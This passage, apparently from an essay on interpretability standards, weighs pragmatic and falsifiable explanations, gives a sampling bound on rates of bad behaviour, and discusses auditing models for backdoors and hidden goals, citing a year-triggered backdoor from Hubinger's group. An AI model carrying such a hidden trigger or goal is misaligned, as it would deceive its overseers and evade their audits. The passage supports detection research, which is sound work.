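These requirements may seem unreasonable, since other sciences rarely meet them. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model. Sharkey and colleagues note that even confused concepts can be useful.

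This reply works for many purposes. An engineer who wants to steer a model needs the steering to work, and an auditor who has found a backdoor doesn't need to understand the rest of the network. The reply is less convincing when someone claims that something is absent from a network. Two explanations of a network that agree on every tested input may disagree on the next one, whereas the two formulations of mechanics also agree on new cases.

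Partial evidence can still support a limited claim of absence. If n randomly chosen inputs produce no bad behaviour, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. Hubinger's group built a backdoor triggered by the year in the prompt, and clean tests would not rule it out if no test prompt mentioned that year. Ordinary testing can provide this evidence without any knowledge of the model's internals, so it is fair to expect more from interpretability.

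Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose standards less strict than proof. An explanation should be about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, describe how causes lead to effects, and be falsifiable, meaning some possible result would show it to be wrong. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), adds virtues such as accuracy, precision and simplicity. It favours compact proofs because a more precise explanation gives a tighter limit and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

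Falsifiability matters most for claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden goal. Finding a hidden goal would refute this claim, but failing to find one is weak evidence for it unless the method would probably have detected one. Researchers can estimate this probability by training models with known hidden goals and counting how many the method finds. An auditor who finds no hidden goal could then report the method's detection rate, such as 19 out of 20, alongside that result. However, goals that arise in ordinary training may be harder to detect than those planted on purpose.
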